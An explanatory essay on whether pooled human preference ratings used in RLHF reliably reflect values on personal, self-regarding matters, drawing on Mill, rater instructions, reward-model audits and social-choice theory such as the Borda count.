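# Whether pooled human preference ratings are a reliable guide to values on personal and self-regarding matters

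## How ratings train an assistant, and which matters are self-regarding

An AI assistant is a language model that its developers have trained in two stages. They first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which enables it to continue almost any passage, including rude and false ones. They then train it further on people's judgements of its answers, a stage usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers are called raters (or, in many papers, annotators or labellers), and developers usually combine many people's ratings into one score.

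Combining ratings makes sense when one answer is more accurate or better organised than another, since most raters will agree and outweigh the occasional careless choice. It makes less obvious sense when a user asks for a short poem about autumn and readers differ over whether they like plain or ornate verse, or when a healthy adult asks for help planning a solo winter climb, knowing that people die on such climbs. Strangers' ratings might be a sound guide to good answers in general but a poor guide to these two requests. Whether they are a poor guide here depends partly on how training uses ratings to shape the assistant's behaviour.

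### From a rater's choice to the assistant's behaviour

In response to the request for a poem, the model writes two, A in a plain style and B in an ornate one, and a rater picks the one she prefers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors. To collect comparisons faster, it had them rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The dataset contained about 33,000 prompts.

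Nobody can pay raters to judge every answer an assistant might ever write, so developers use the comparisons to build a stand-in. This is the reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, ties those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. It is about 0.73 if A leads by 1 point and about 0.95 if A leads by 3. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

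Only the gap between two scores enters the formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the scores of all the answers to a given prompt leaves every probability unchanged. So a score only ranks an answer against other answers to the same prompt, and a poem's score can't be meaningfully compared with the score of a climbing plan.

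In the last step, the reward model scores the assistant's answers to a batch of prompts, with no raters involved, and a training algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant drifts far from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for answers fairly similar to the ones raters saw. A setting called β (beta) controls the size of the penalty.

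### One score for everybody

The formula has no term for the person who is choosing. Developers fit a single score, r_A, and assume it serves every rater. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models for differences between raters, notes that the standard method drops the index that records which rater made which choice. Modeling individual tastes would require a separate score function r_i for each person i, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) starts from that.

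*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the usual justification for the formula, which is that each answer has some hidden worth and random noise enters each choice. This reasonably describes one person wavering between two similar answers. But when it is applied to a whole pool of raters with a single r, the taste of the rater who loves ornate verse counts as noise.

In that case, developers fit the score to an average. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines this average as the pooled win probability, which is the mean of the raters' individual probabilities of picking A over B. A pooled reward is a score that developers fit to such an average as if the raters shared one set of preferences.

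Very different groups of raters can produce the same score. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always pick the plain poem and 40 always pick the ornate one. The pooled probability of picking the plain poem is 0.6, which puts it about 0.41 points ahead. The lead is the same if all 100 raters lean slightly towards plain verse and each picks it six times in ten. The score describes everyone in the second group fairly well but no one in the first, and a developer who looks only at the score cannot tell which group produced it.

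The last training step can then widen the gap. In the idealised solution that Rafailov and colleagues use, the trained assistant's odds of writing A rather than B equal its original odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). If the odds started even and β is 1, the assistant writes the plain poem 60% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, it writes the plain poem more than 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but it can still turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour in the assistant.

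Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the recorded comparisons. It uses the same data and formula, so it has the same problem of whose preferences count, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

The contractors whose choices trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Some of the disagreement is surely due to haste or inattention, but some may not be. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are judgements made under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable raters may disagree. An agreement rate does not distinguish mistakes from honest differences.

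There is evidence on the other side too. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the left-out raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. This small drop means the models had learned more than the quirks of particular contractors. But the figure covers every sort of prompt, and all the raters had passed the same screening. It could be high because people agree about which summary is clearer, in which case it would tell us very little about poems.

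Personal requests were not rare in the data. Open-ended writing and brainstorming together made up about 57% of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues wrote examples to show what users typically sent, including requests for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and for ideas on regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Opinions on the story will vary with taste, while the career question concerns the life of the person asking, whom the rater has never met.

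### Self-regarding matters, and whether there are any

A self-regarding matter is a choice whose effects fall mainly on the person who makes it. The idea comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force or the pressure of opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. He excluded children from this rule. Mill described a part of life that "directly, and in the first instance" affects only the person himself, or affects others only with their free and undeceived consent. It includes what he called "liberty of tastes and pursuits", which covers the freedom to plan one's life to suit one's own character.

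The qualification matters because of the obvious objection that hardly anything a person does affects nobody else. Mill raises it himself. On this objection, people who ruin their health or fortune hurt those who depend on them, deprive everyone else of what they might have contributed, and set a bad example. If the winter climber falls, her parents may grieve, her employer may be short a worker, and a rescue team may have to go up after her in the dark. Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, reports a more radical version from the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who says the mere presence of a Catholic may pain a devout Calvinist as much as a blow to the face. If that kind of pain counts, the only self-regarding acts left are trivial ones that no one wanted to forbid.

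Mill grants that self-regarding conduct affects other people, sometimes seriously. But he stops counting conduct as self-regarding when it breaks a definite obligation to a particular person, or when it causes definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to an individual or the public. A man who squanders his money and cannot pay his debts deserves blame for the unpaid debts, and he would deserve it equally if he had lost the money in a prudent investment. A policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, but nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. The remaining harm is diffuse, and Mill thinks society can bear it for the sake of freedom. To the objection that such conduct sets a bad example, he replies that if it really hurts the person who engages in it, other people can see that hurt too.

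Whether the climber's choice is self-regarding therefore depends on her circumstances. Others have a claim if she has small children and no one else to support them, or if her route could send an avalanche onto a road. Inconvenience probably doesn't give her employer a claim unless she has promised to be at work. The rescue team is a harder case because its members would face real danger, but only if something went wrong, and they knew that when they volunteered or took the job. Mill doesn't say how definite a risk to others must be before a choice stops being self-regarding, so reasonable people could disagree about this one.

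Scholars have tried to say more exactly which effects count. As Ten recounts, J. C. Rees proposed that self-regarding acts are those that don't affect other people's *interests*, where an interest is something that social standards recognise as important. Ten objects that the majority's standards would then determine how much liberty a minority has, although Mill wanted protection from the majority. Ten instead reads Mill as distinguishing reasons for interference more than kinds of act. Danger to others counts as a reason to stop a practice, but other people's disgust or belief that it is wrong never does by itself. This reading can handle the Calvinist case because it accepts that he is distressed but gives his distress no weight. The same distinction applies to ratings. A rater may mark down a climbing plan because it leaves out the rescue team, or because she dislikes the thought of anyone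 climbing alone, which is an external preference (a preference about what other people do or get).

Mill was writing about compulsion, however, and an assistant that lectures the climber does not compel her. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* stresses that he allowed advice, warnings and exhortation even about self-regarding conduct, so his principle does not forbid an assistant to argue against the climb. It does not condemn helping her either. In his last chapter, Mill concludes that others must be free to advise people to do whatever they may do at their own risk, though he expresses some doubt about advisers who make money from it. A study of ratings can use his distinction between self-regarding matters and those that affect others, but his rule about coercion does not settle how an assistant ought to answer.

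### Taste and private conduct

The poem and the climb both look like the user's own business, but much of the climb has nothing to do with taste. A question of taste is one on which two well-informed people can differ without either being mistaken, such as whether verse should be plain or ornate. The climb is private conduct, but it also depends on facts about the snowpack, the hours of daylight and how fast an unprotected hand freezes, and somebody who gets them wrong may die. Which of two knots holds in an icy rope has a right answer, even though the choice is the climber's own, and the pooled judgement of people who know ropes could be an excellent guide to it.

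Matters of taste can also affect other people, as the look of a new town hall affects the townspeople who have to walk past it.

Only the climber can settle how much the summit is worth to her. Mill describes a similar case, in which a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him. Mill argues that a bystander may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible and not certain, only the man can judge whether his motive justifies the risk, so the bystander should warn him and not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. A request for help with a winter climb likewise combines factual questions, on which other people may know more than the climber, with a value judgement that is hers to make. A rater who compares two whole answers gives a single verdict that covers both.

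### Whose question the rater is judging

It also matters who asked the question. A rating is first-person when the rater asked it, as when a chat user presses the thumbs-up button, and third-person when the question is someone else's, real or invented. The InstructGPT ratings were largely third-person, since customers had sent in most of the prompts. The raters had to infer what each customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's guess may differ from what the customer intended.

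The rater's guess will usually be close for a request to summarise a page, but for the climb the rater has to guess a stranger's skill, her family and how much she wants to climb this mountain. Mill thought the most ordinary people have means of knowledge about their own feelings and circumstances "immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. This empirical claim may be false of some people on some subjects, but the third-person rater has only a few lines of text to go on.

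First-person ratings remove that handicap, but other problems remain. The climber who rates a plan at her desk has not yet tried it. Developers can also pool first-person ratings. If a thousand users each rate a poem written for them, and the developer fits a single reward function r to all the ratings, the minority taste is still lost in the average.

Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) contrasts asking raters whether most people would find an answer offensive with asking whether the system should be able to produce it. A rater might, without contradicting herself, want stern warnings for herself, expect most people to want them too, and believe that an adult who asks for a route should get one.

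### What "reliable" can mean

Coyne argues that developers seldom make clear what role they give to raters. Raters might apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for. They might supply evidence about some fact. Or they might have authority to decide as representatives of a wider public, in which case their ratings settle the matter even if another panel would have chosen differently. Anyone who asks whether ratings are reliable is treating them as evidence, and so has to say what they are evidence of.

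Pooled ratings might be evidence of what most people prefer. A pooled reward is built in a way that brings it closer to this target than to any other, though "most people" has to mean people like the raters. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. A more representative sample would help here, because if 60% of the public prefers plain verse, the ratings will show it.

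The ratings might instead be evidence of what this user prefers. Improving the sample can't close the gap between this user's preference and the majority's. In the divided pool, where 40 people in 100 always choose the ornate poem, a pooled reward that perfectly captures the majority's preference still scores the wrong poem higher for two users in five. When nearly everybody agrees on a question, pooling gets few users' preferences wrong. So the size of the problem depends on how much people differ over personal questions, which surveys can measure.

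Or the ratings might be evidence of what this user would endorse on reflection, meaning what she would still approve of after information, time and thought. This can differ from her immediate choice. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* discusses this gap as the inversion problem and illustrates it with a "smart pantry" system that watches someone eat. He takes the Doritos whenever they are there, so the system infers that he prefers them, although he would rather eat something healthier and is giving in to habit. Raters can err in the same way, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

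For the poem, the answer the user prefers is probably the one she would later endorse, although an ornate poem might become tiresome by the third reading. For the climb, the two can differ. She may enjoy a breezy, encouraging plan, then get frostbite and wish it had included a firm time to turn back. Or a page of warnings may persuade her to stay at home, and she may approve of the advice for a week but regret following it for years. She chooses between the answers before any of this happens, so her rating is at best a prediction of which one she will later endorse.

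## Documents and audits: what raters are asked and what reward models learn

What we can learn from a rating of a climbing plan depends partly on what the developer asked the rater to do. Some developers have published their requests, and the early accounts differ a good deal.

### What developers have asked for

OpenAI told the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", according to the instructions Coyne quotes. A poem about autumn is rarely untruthful or harmful, so a rater must choose between plain and ornate verse on helpfulness alone, which probably means using her own taste or guessing the customer's.

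The difficulty in the climbing case is the word "harmless", which Ouyang and colleagues explain as not causing physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. The climber is one of those people, so a plan that may get her killed is harmful on this definition, just as a plan to hurt somebody else is. The definition does not make Mill's distinction between a risk she chooses for herself and a risk she imposes on others.

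Contractors who were unsure could ask the researchers in a shared chat room. OpenAI had chosen these contractors partly by comparing their choices with the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement, and by grading the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts. In a passage that Coyne quotes, the InstructGPT team acknowledges that they are "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

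Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) chose not to define "helpful" and "harmless" and let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". They selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They banned a few who did very poor work but did not filter anyone for agreement, and average agreement was only about 63%. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller, more closely checked dataset.

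Anthropic's workers also made up their own requests. They could talk to the model about any text-based task, including their own plans and decisions, and at each turn they picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. This is close to a first-person rating, although workers paid to think of requests may ask for things they have no use for, such as a poem.

In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more* harmful reply. If a worker asked about the solo winter climb in the first task, a detailed route would probably be picked as the more helpful reply. In the second, the same route might be picked as the more harmful one, and training would then push the assistant away from it. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Models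 trained on a mixture handled both kinds, and larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. Still, the training signal for a borderline request may depend heavily on which task the worker was doing.

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, object to this hands-off approach. They argue that without a clear account of acceptable behaviour, workers' judgements will be inconsistent and ethical standards will slip. They cite experiments by Wu and Aji in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This objection is serious for the climb, because raters could prefer a fluent plan with the wrong turn-back time to a curt one with the right time. It is much weaker for the poem, because if readers differ about verse, an accurate survey would produce inconsistent ratings.

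DeepMind gave raters of its 2022 assistant Sparrow a narrower job. It selected them by education and command of English, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), and asked them whether an answer broke particular rules. One rule that Coyne quotes is "Do not offer financial advice". What an adult does with her own savings is about as self-regarding as a choice can be, at least if no one depends on her, but DeepMind decided by rule that Sparrow should not advise on it. The raters only had to spot violations, so they could have agreed on every case without revealing whether people want financial advice from an assistant.

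Some evidence suggests that raters agree more when they judge aspects of an answer separately. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety as two questions, and agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When they gave one overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.65%, a fairly large drop given that coin flips would produce 50%. They also agreed more with the researchers when the questions were separate.

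One plausible reason is that two raters can agree on how useful and how dangerous a climbing plan is but still weigh the danger differently. Asking about usefulness and danger separately leaves that weighing out of the ratings. In *Safe RLHF*, the developer does it instead, by setting the balance between the two scores during training, so the decision moves from the raters to the developer rather than to the climber.

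Recent practice is harder to describe. Coyne's survey was published in 2026, but the training methods it classifies come from papers of 2019 to 2024, and he finds that developers often explain their choices about raters only partly or not at all. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the responses instead of a person, at roughly a tenth of the cost by one estimate that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues report. These ratings reflect human preferences only indirectly, through whatever the judging model has learned about them.

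### Three jobs a rater might have

Coyne's distinction between extension, evidence and authority is useful because each role calls for different raters, a different question and a different way of combining the answers. The table uses his scheme, with made-up questions for the poem and the climb.

| The rater's role | Whom to recruit | A question about the poem | A question about the climb | How to combine replies |
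|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which poem best fits our house style? | Which plan best fits company policy? | A majority vote usually suffices |
| Give evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Does the metre hold to the last line? | Does the plan leave enough daylight for the descent? | A majority vote usually suffices |
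| Give evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Which poem would most readers like? | Would most people find this plan too reckless? | Keep the percentages |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative panel | Which style should the assistant use by default? | Should the assistant help an adult plan this climb? | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is the usual starting point |

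The last column matters because panel size affects how often the minority's taste appears in the data. Suppose the developer shows each pair of poems to a random panel from the pool in which 60 raters in 100 always choose plain verse, and records only the majority's choice. The plain poem wins 60% of the time with one rater per pair, about 65% with panels of three, and about 85% with panels of 25. Larger panels improve the data on factual questions, provided each rater is right more often than not, but on questions of taste they increasingly remove the minority's preference.

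Coyne treats InstructGPT as a case of extension, and Anthropic's and DeepMind's work as cases of evidence. (Sparrow arguably counts as both, since its designers chose the rules that the raters applied.) He also finds that some projects undermined their own approach. Anthropic, for example, relied on its workers' independent judgement but discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel. A rater who is told only that answers should be helpful and harmless may also not know whether to apply company policy, her own standards or her community's. Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains why agreement between raters is so often low. If so, two raters with identical taste in verse could still pick different poems because one is choosing for herself and the other for the public, and disagreement in the data would be a poor measure of how much tastes differ.

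For matters of style he recommends extension, perhaps mixed with evidence about what customers like. He argues that no fact settles whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, and that the company has something like a property right in how its product talks. This seems reasonable for the assistant's default tone. It is less convincing for the poem, because a right over how the product talks doesn't give the company much say over the style of something the user has asked for and will keep.

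Coyne's more general advice fits the climb well. He wants developers to break ratings into separate dimensions and use a different process for each, so that people who know snow would judge the avalanche risk and someone else would judge whether the assistant should help at all. His candidates for that second role are the designers, the community and a panel that represents the community. The scheme has no separate place for the wishes of the person who asked, though her wishes seem to count most on a self-regarding matter. Raters could also supply evidence about her wishes, but they would be guessing because they don't know her.

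### What screening for agreement removes

According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers commonly check whether raters agree with one another and with experts, then keep those who agree with the experts most. This is a sensible way to screen out careless raters when a question has a right answer. But there are no experts in the relevant sense on questions of taste, so the test measures whether raters like what the researchers like.

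Suppose the researchers all prefer plain verse, and every applicant agrees with them on 85% of the test items that don't involve verse. An applicant who loves ornate verse disagrees with them on every item that does. If a tenth of the items involve verse, she scores 76.5% and passes a 75% cut-off. If a fifth do, she scores 68% and fails, while an equally careful applicant who likes plain verse scores 88%. In that case, all the raters who pass would prefer plain verse even though the applicants were divided and nobody cheated or was careless, and the reported agreement on verse would look excellent.

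The same can happen with the climb. If the researchers think a responsible assistant talks people out of solo winter routes, applicants who would share the route score lower. Those who pass might know exactly as much about mountains as those who fail.

Screening raters for agreement with one another has a similar effect, even when the researchers have no view of their own, because it screens out people with minority tastes. Coyne concludes that neither test suits a developer who wants to learn what a population prefers, or who wants raters to decide on its behalf. Some disagreement is to be expected in both cases.

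It is unclear how much variation OpenAI's screening removed. A second group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test and whose ratings were not used for training, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. So the test did not select an unusually like-minded group overall. But Ouyang and colleagues say more work is needed on how the models perform when people disagree about the desired behaviour.

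### Whose opinions finished reward models favour

Researchers can also learn what ratings teach by examining the scores a finished reward model gives. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this with seven open models, mostly during 2024. One set of questions came from Pew surveys of Americans. It had 493 multiple-choice items on subjects such as politics, science and personal relationships, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Another set came from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots.

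Elle had each reward model score every possible reply to a question and turned the scores into percentages with the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two replies. Elle measured how closely these percentages matched those of real respondents, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

On PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver, a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, to 0.930 for Pythia7B. The match depended more on the reward model than on the group it was compared with, but the models tended to put the groups in the same order. On the Pew questions, the rank correlation between models averaged 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orderings. It was higher for income brackets (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05). The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education.

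That result is a little surprising, and it may partly reflect how the measure works. A reward model that is nearly indifferent between two replies, with percentages near 50–50, will look closer to a group that splits 60–40 than to one that splits 90–10. Elle found poor matches with some religious groups and with people at the political extremes, and these groups may well be more united than most. Indifferent models could therefore produce these poor matches, as could models that lean against those groups.

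A second reason for caution is that a person's own opinion on a survey question can differ from what she thinks an assistant should say about it. A devout rater, for example, may well reward a neutral answer about religion. Also, at least one of the seven models, Starling, learned from AI feedback, so its scores are not a direct record of human ratings.

Elle also tried to get the pooled reward models to score answers as a particular demographic group would, by putting a crude description of the group before each question. This barely helped, and most of the models matched the groups better without the description.

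### The greatest thing ever

Survey questions offer a handful of replies. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead had ten open reward models score every possible single-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which is almost purely a question of taste. A token is the unit of text that a language model handles, often a word or part of one, and the models' vocabularies held roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

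Two reward models from the same developer ranked words quite differently. The one built on Google's Gemma ranked mostly versions of "love" at the top, along with "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Meta's Llama ranked "freedom" first, followed by "love", "life" and, further down, "opportunity". Neither ranking is wrong, but a developer would train a different answer into an assistant depending on which model they used.

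Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with human choices from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items (things, people or ideas) and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million such choices among more than 7,300 items. The average rank correlation between the website's list and a reward model's list was 0.29, which means the two lists would put a random pair of items in the same order about 64% of the time. Two reward models would agree with each other about 77% of the time.

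Some of the largest gaps concerned private life. The website's users ranked "human sexual activity" 45th, while the reward models ranked it around 5,900th on average. "Sex" ranked about 70th among the users and about 2,000th in the models. The comparison is rough, because the website's users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and nobody asked them what an assistant should say. People can value sex highly and still prefer a chatbot that doesn't bring it up, so a low score for the word may reflect what they want from a chatbot more than what they value in life.

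Other low scores look more like mistakes in learning. "Black people" ranked about 200th on the website and about 6,600th in the models. In the Llama-based model described above, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of all possible answers. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for such groups appear disproportionately often in unsafe replies that raters rejected. A rater who rejects an abusive reply about gay people is not criticizing gay people and may be defending them. But the training data record only that the reply lost, so the reward model can learn to give the word a low score. Even ratings that faithfully reflect raters' views can therefore produce a reward that misrepresents those views, in this case about sexuality, which Mill would have left to the individual.

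The reward models also tended to give more common words higher scores. When the question was about the "best" thing ever, all ten models showed this effect, but only two still did after Christian and colleagues adjusted for positive words being common. When the question was about the "worst" thing, eight of ten still showed it after that adjustment. Raters have no obvious reason to want this. Christian and colleagues think the effect may have come from pre-training, when the underlying language model learned which words are frequent, and that it may help explain why assistants write such generic prose. If they are right, the lover of ornate verse has an additional problem that no change in the pool of raters would fix.

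### How much comes from the ratings

Developers usually build a reward model from a pre-trained language model, so a high score for "freedom" might come from the raters or from the pre-training text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tried to separate the two. They first compared ten open reward models on 54 versions of the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" questions, using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (achieving one's own goals) and communion (relationships with others). On the positive questions, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Gemma did, and the difference was medium-sized. The researchers then found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the underlying Llama and Gemma models, including the versions that had only been pre-trained.

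That is suggestive, but the ten models also differed in their ratings and training methods. So the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. Any systematic difference between the results therefore has to come from the starting model.

During training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start, narrowed, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. The ratings moved the models closer together by raising the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "marriages" and "families". In tests with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second source, more data meant a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it.

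This did not work for every model. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A Llama–Gemma pair from another team still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, although that team had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings. The experiments used small models and one-word answers, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a page of advice about a mountain.

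Pooled ratings are probably weakest as a record of what raters think on topics that few comparisons cover. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons may contain thousands of summaries but few or no requests about solo climbing. The reward model then has to extrapolate from ratings of other things and from what its starting model learned in pre-training. It would give a climbing plan a precise-looking score whether or not raters had compared any such plans.

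Outsiders cannot easily check this for the assistants that most people use. All these audits examined open reward models, largely from academic groups and small developers, and Christian and colleagues noted in 2025 that no major industrial or nonprofit lab had released one. They add that even for the open models, poor documentation of training data makes it hard to tell what caused a score. If a commercial assistant discourages the climber, she cannot tell whether raters thought her plan unwise, were following company policy, or never saw a question like hers.

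## Theory: what a pooled reward measures when tastes differ

Theorists often set aside unclear instructions, thin data and the starting model's biases. They assume that raters choose honestly, that developers can collect unlimited comparisons, and that the reward model fits those comparisons as well as any set of scores could. Even then, a pooled reward can misrepresent the raters, because it fits a single set of scores to everyone's choices.

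### From a 60/40 split to near-uniform verse

In the divided pool, 60 raters in 100 always pick the plain poem and 40 always pick the ornate one. Developers look for the gap d between the two scores that makes these choices most probable, which means maximising

0.6 × ln σ(d) + 0.4 × ln(1 − σ(d))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the Bradley–Terry probability of picking the plain poem. The expression has slope 0.6 − σ(d), so it peaks when the predicted probability σ(d) equals 0.6, the share of plain choices in the data. Solving for d gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, which is the logarithm of the majority's odds of 1.5 to 1.

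A similar argument explains why the last stage of training multiplies the assistant's starting odds by exp(d/β). The penalty for drifting from the starting model is β times the average logarithm of the factor by which training has changed each answer's probability. At the best trade-off, the plain poem's extra score must exactly cover its extra penalty, which gives

odds of plain after training = starting odds × 1.5^(1/β)

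A small β therefore raises the majority's odds to a high power. When β is 0.1, the power is ten, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. An assistant that started out writing plain and ornate poems equally often would then write about 58 plain poems for each ornate one. The table gives the same calculation for other majorities.

| Raters who prefer plain | Plain poems, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
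|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case where the assistant virtually disregards the minority's preference. They attribute it mainly to the starting model, because the formula also multiplies by that model's odds. Suppose the starting model writes ornate verse nine times in ten and plain verse otherwise. With β at 1, the odds of plain verse after training are 1/9 × 1.5, or 1 to 6, so the assistant writes plain poems only 14% of the time although most raters prefer them. Collapse can therefore favour a minority as well as a majority.

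In experiments on two small language models, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses to the same prompt and found that the starting model often assigned one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the response gets longer.

The 98% figure describes an ideal end point, and real assistants may stay well short of it because developers often stop training early. Reward models also tend to overfit their comparisons. Xiao and colleagues point out that β may then partly correct scores that are too large or too small, in which case its distorting effect would be fairly minor.

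They also propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal assistant would write plain and ornate poems in the same proportions as the raters' preferences. This would probably not serve users better. If 60% of users prefer plain verse, 40% prefer ornate, and the assistant does not know who is asking, a 60/40 mixture gives users the style they prefer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always writing plain verse does so 60% of the time. The mixture does help a user who prefers ornate verse and is willing to ask again, since she gets an ornate poem after two or three requests on average rather than 59. But an assistant that knew her taste could write one the first time.

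### An unintended voting rule

With only two poems, the pooled reward gives the majority's favourite the higher score, but with three or more the majority's favourite may not score highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward can give each answer any score.

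The proof extends the calculation for two poems, where the best fit matched the observed share of choices. With more answers, one set of scores usually can't match every pair, but the best fit still matches each answer's total wins over all its opponents. If the fit predicted fewer total wins for an answer than it actually had, raising that answer's score slightly would improve the fit. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the answer with more actual wins must get the higher score.

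Suppose raters compare a plain poem (A), a moderately decorated one (B) and a very ornate one (C). Sixty per cent rank them A, B, C. The other forty per cent like some decoration and rank them B, C, A.

| | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B, moderate | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C, ornate | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60% of raters like A best. B's score is about 0.31 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 58% of raters would pick B over A, when in fact 60% would pick A. If the assistant started out equally likely to write each option and β were 0.1, it would end up writing B about 95% of the time. A pooled reward therefore doesn't reliably match a majority vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over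 a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head.

Poem C determines the outcome even though nobody ranks it first. If the developer leaves it out, A beats B by the earlier 0.405. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* discusses a related problem with near-duplicates. A language model may produce many slight variants of one answer, and adding them to the comparisons can change the scores of quite different answers, even though the number of variants is not evidence of what anybody likes.

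B has some merit because it is no one's last choice. According to the same survey, Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and a classic complaint is that this rewards blandness. Broad acceptability is a good reason to choose B for a plaque in a public park, where everybody has to read the same poem, but a weak reason when each user reads her own. The assistant could then give everyone her first choice by showing A to the 60% and B to the 40%.

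Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their tastes, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the majority who prefer plain verse claimed to like the ornate poem better than the moderate one, B's score would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but users who rate their own assistant with a thumbs-up button might.

The outcome also depends on how the developer records the votes, so the Borda result does not hold for every dataset. Suppose she shows each pair to a large panel and keeps only the majority's choice. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, fitting the reward to those choices ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. A then comes first because it beats both its rivals. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*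 cites a 2025 proof that reward fitting also respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

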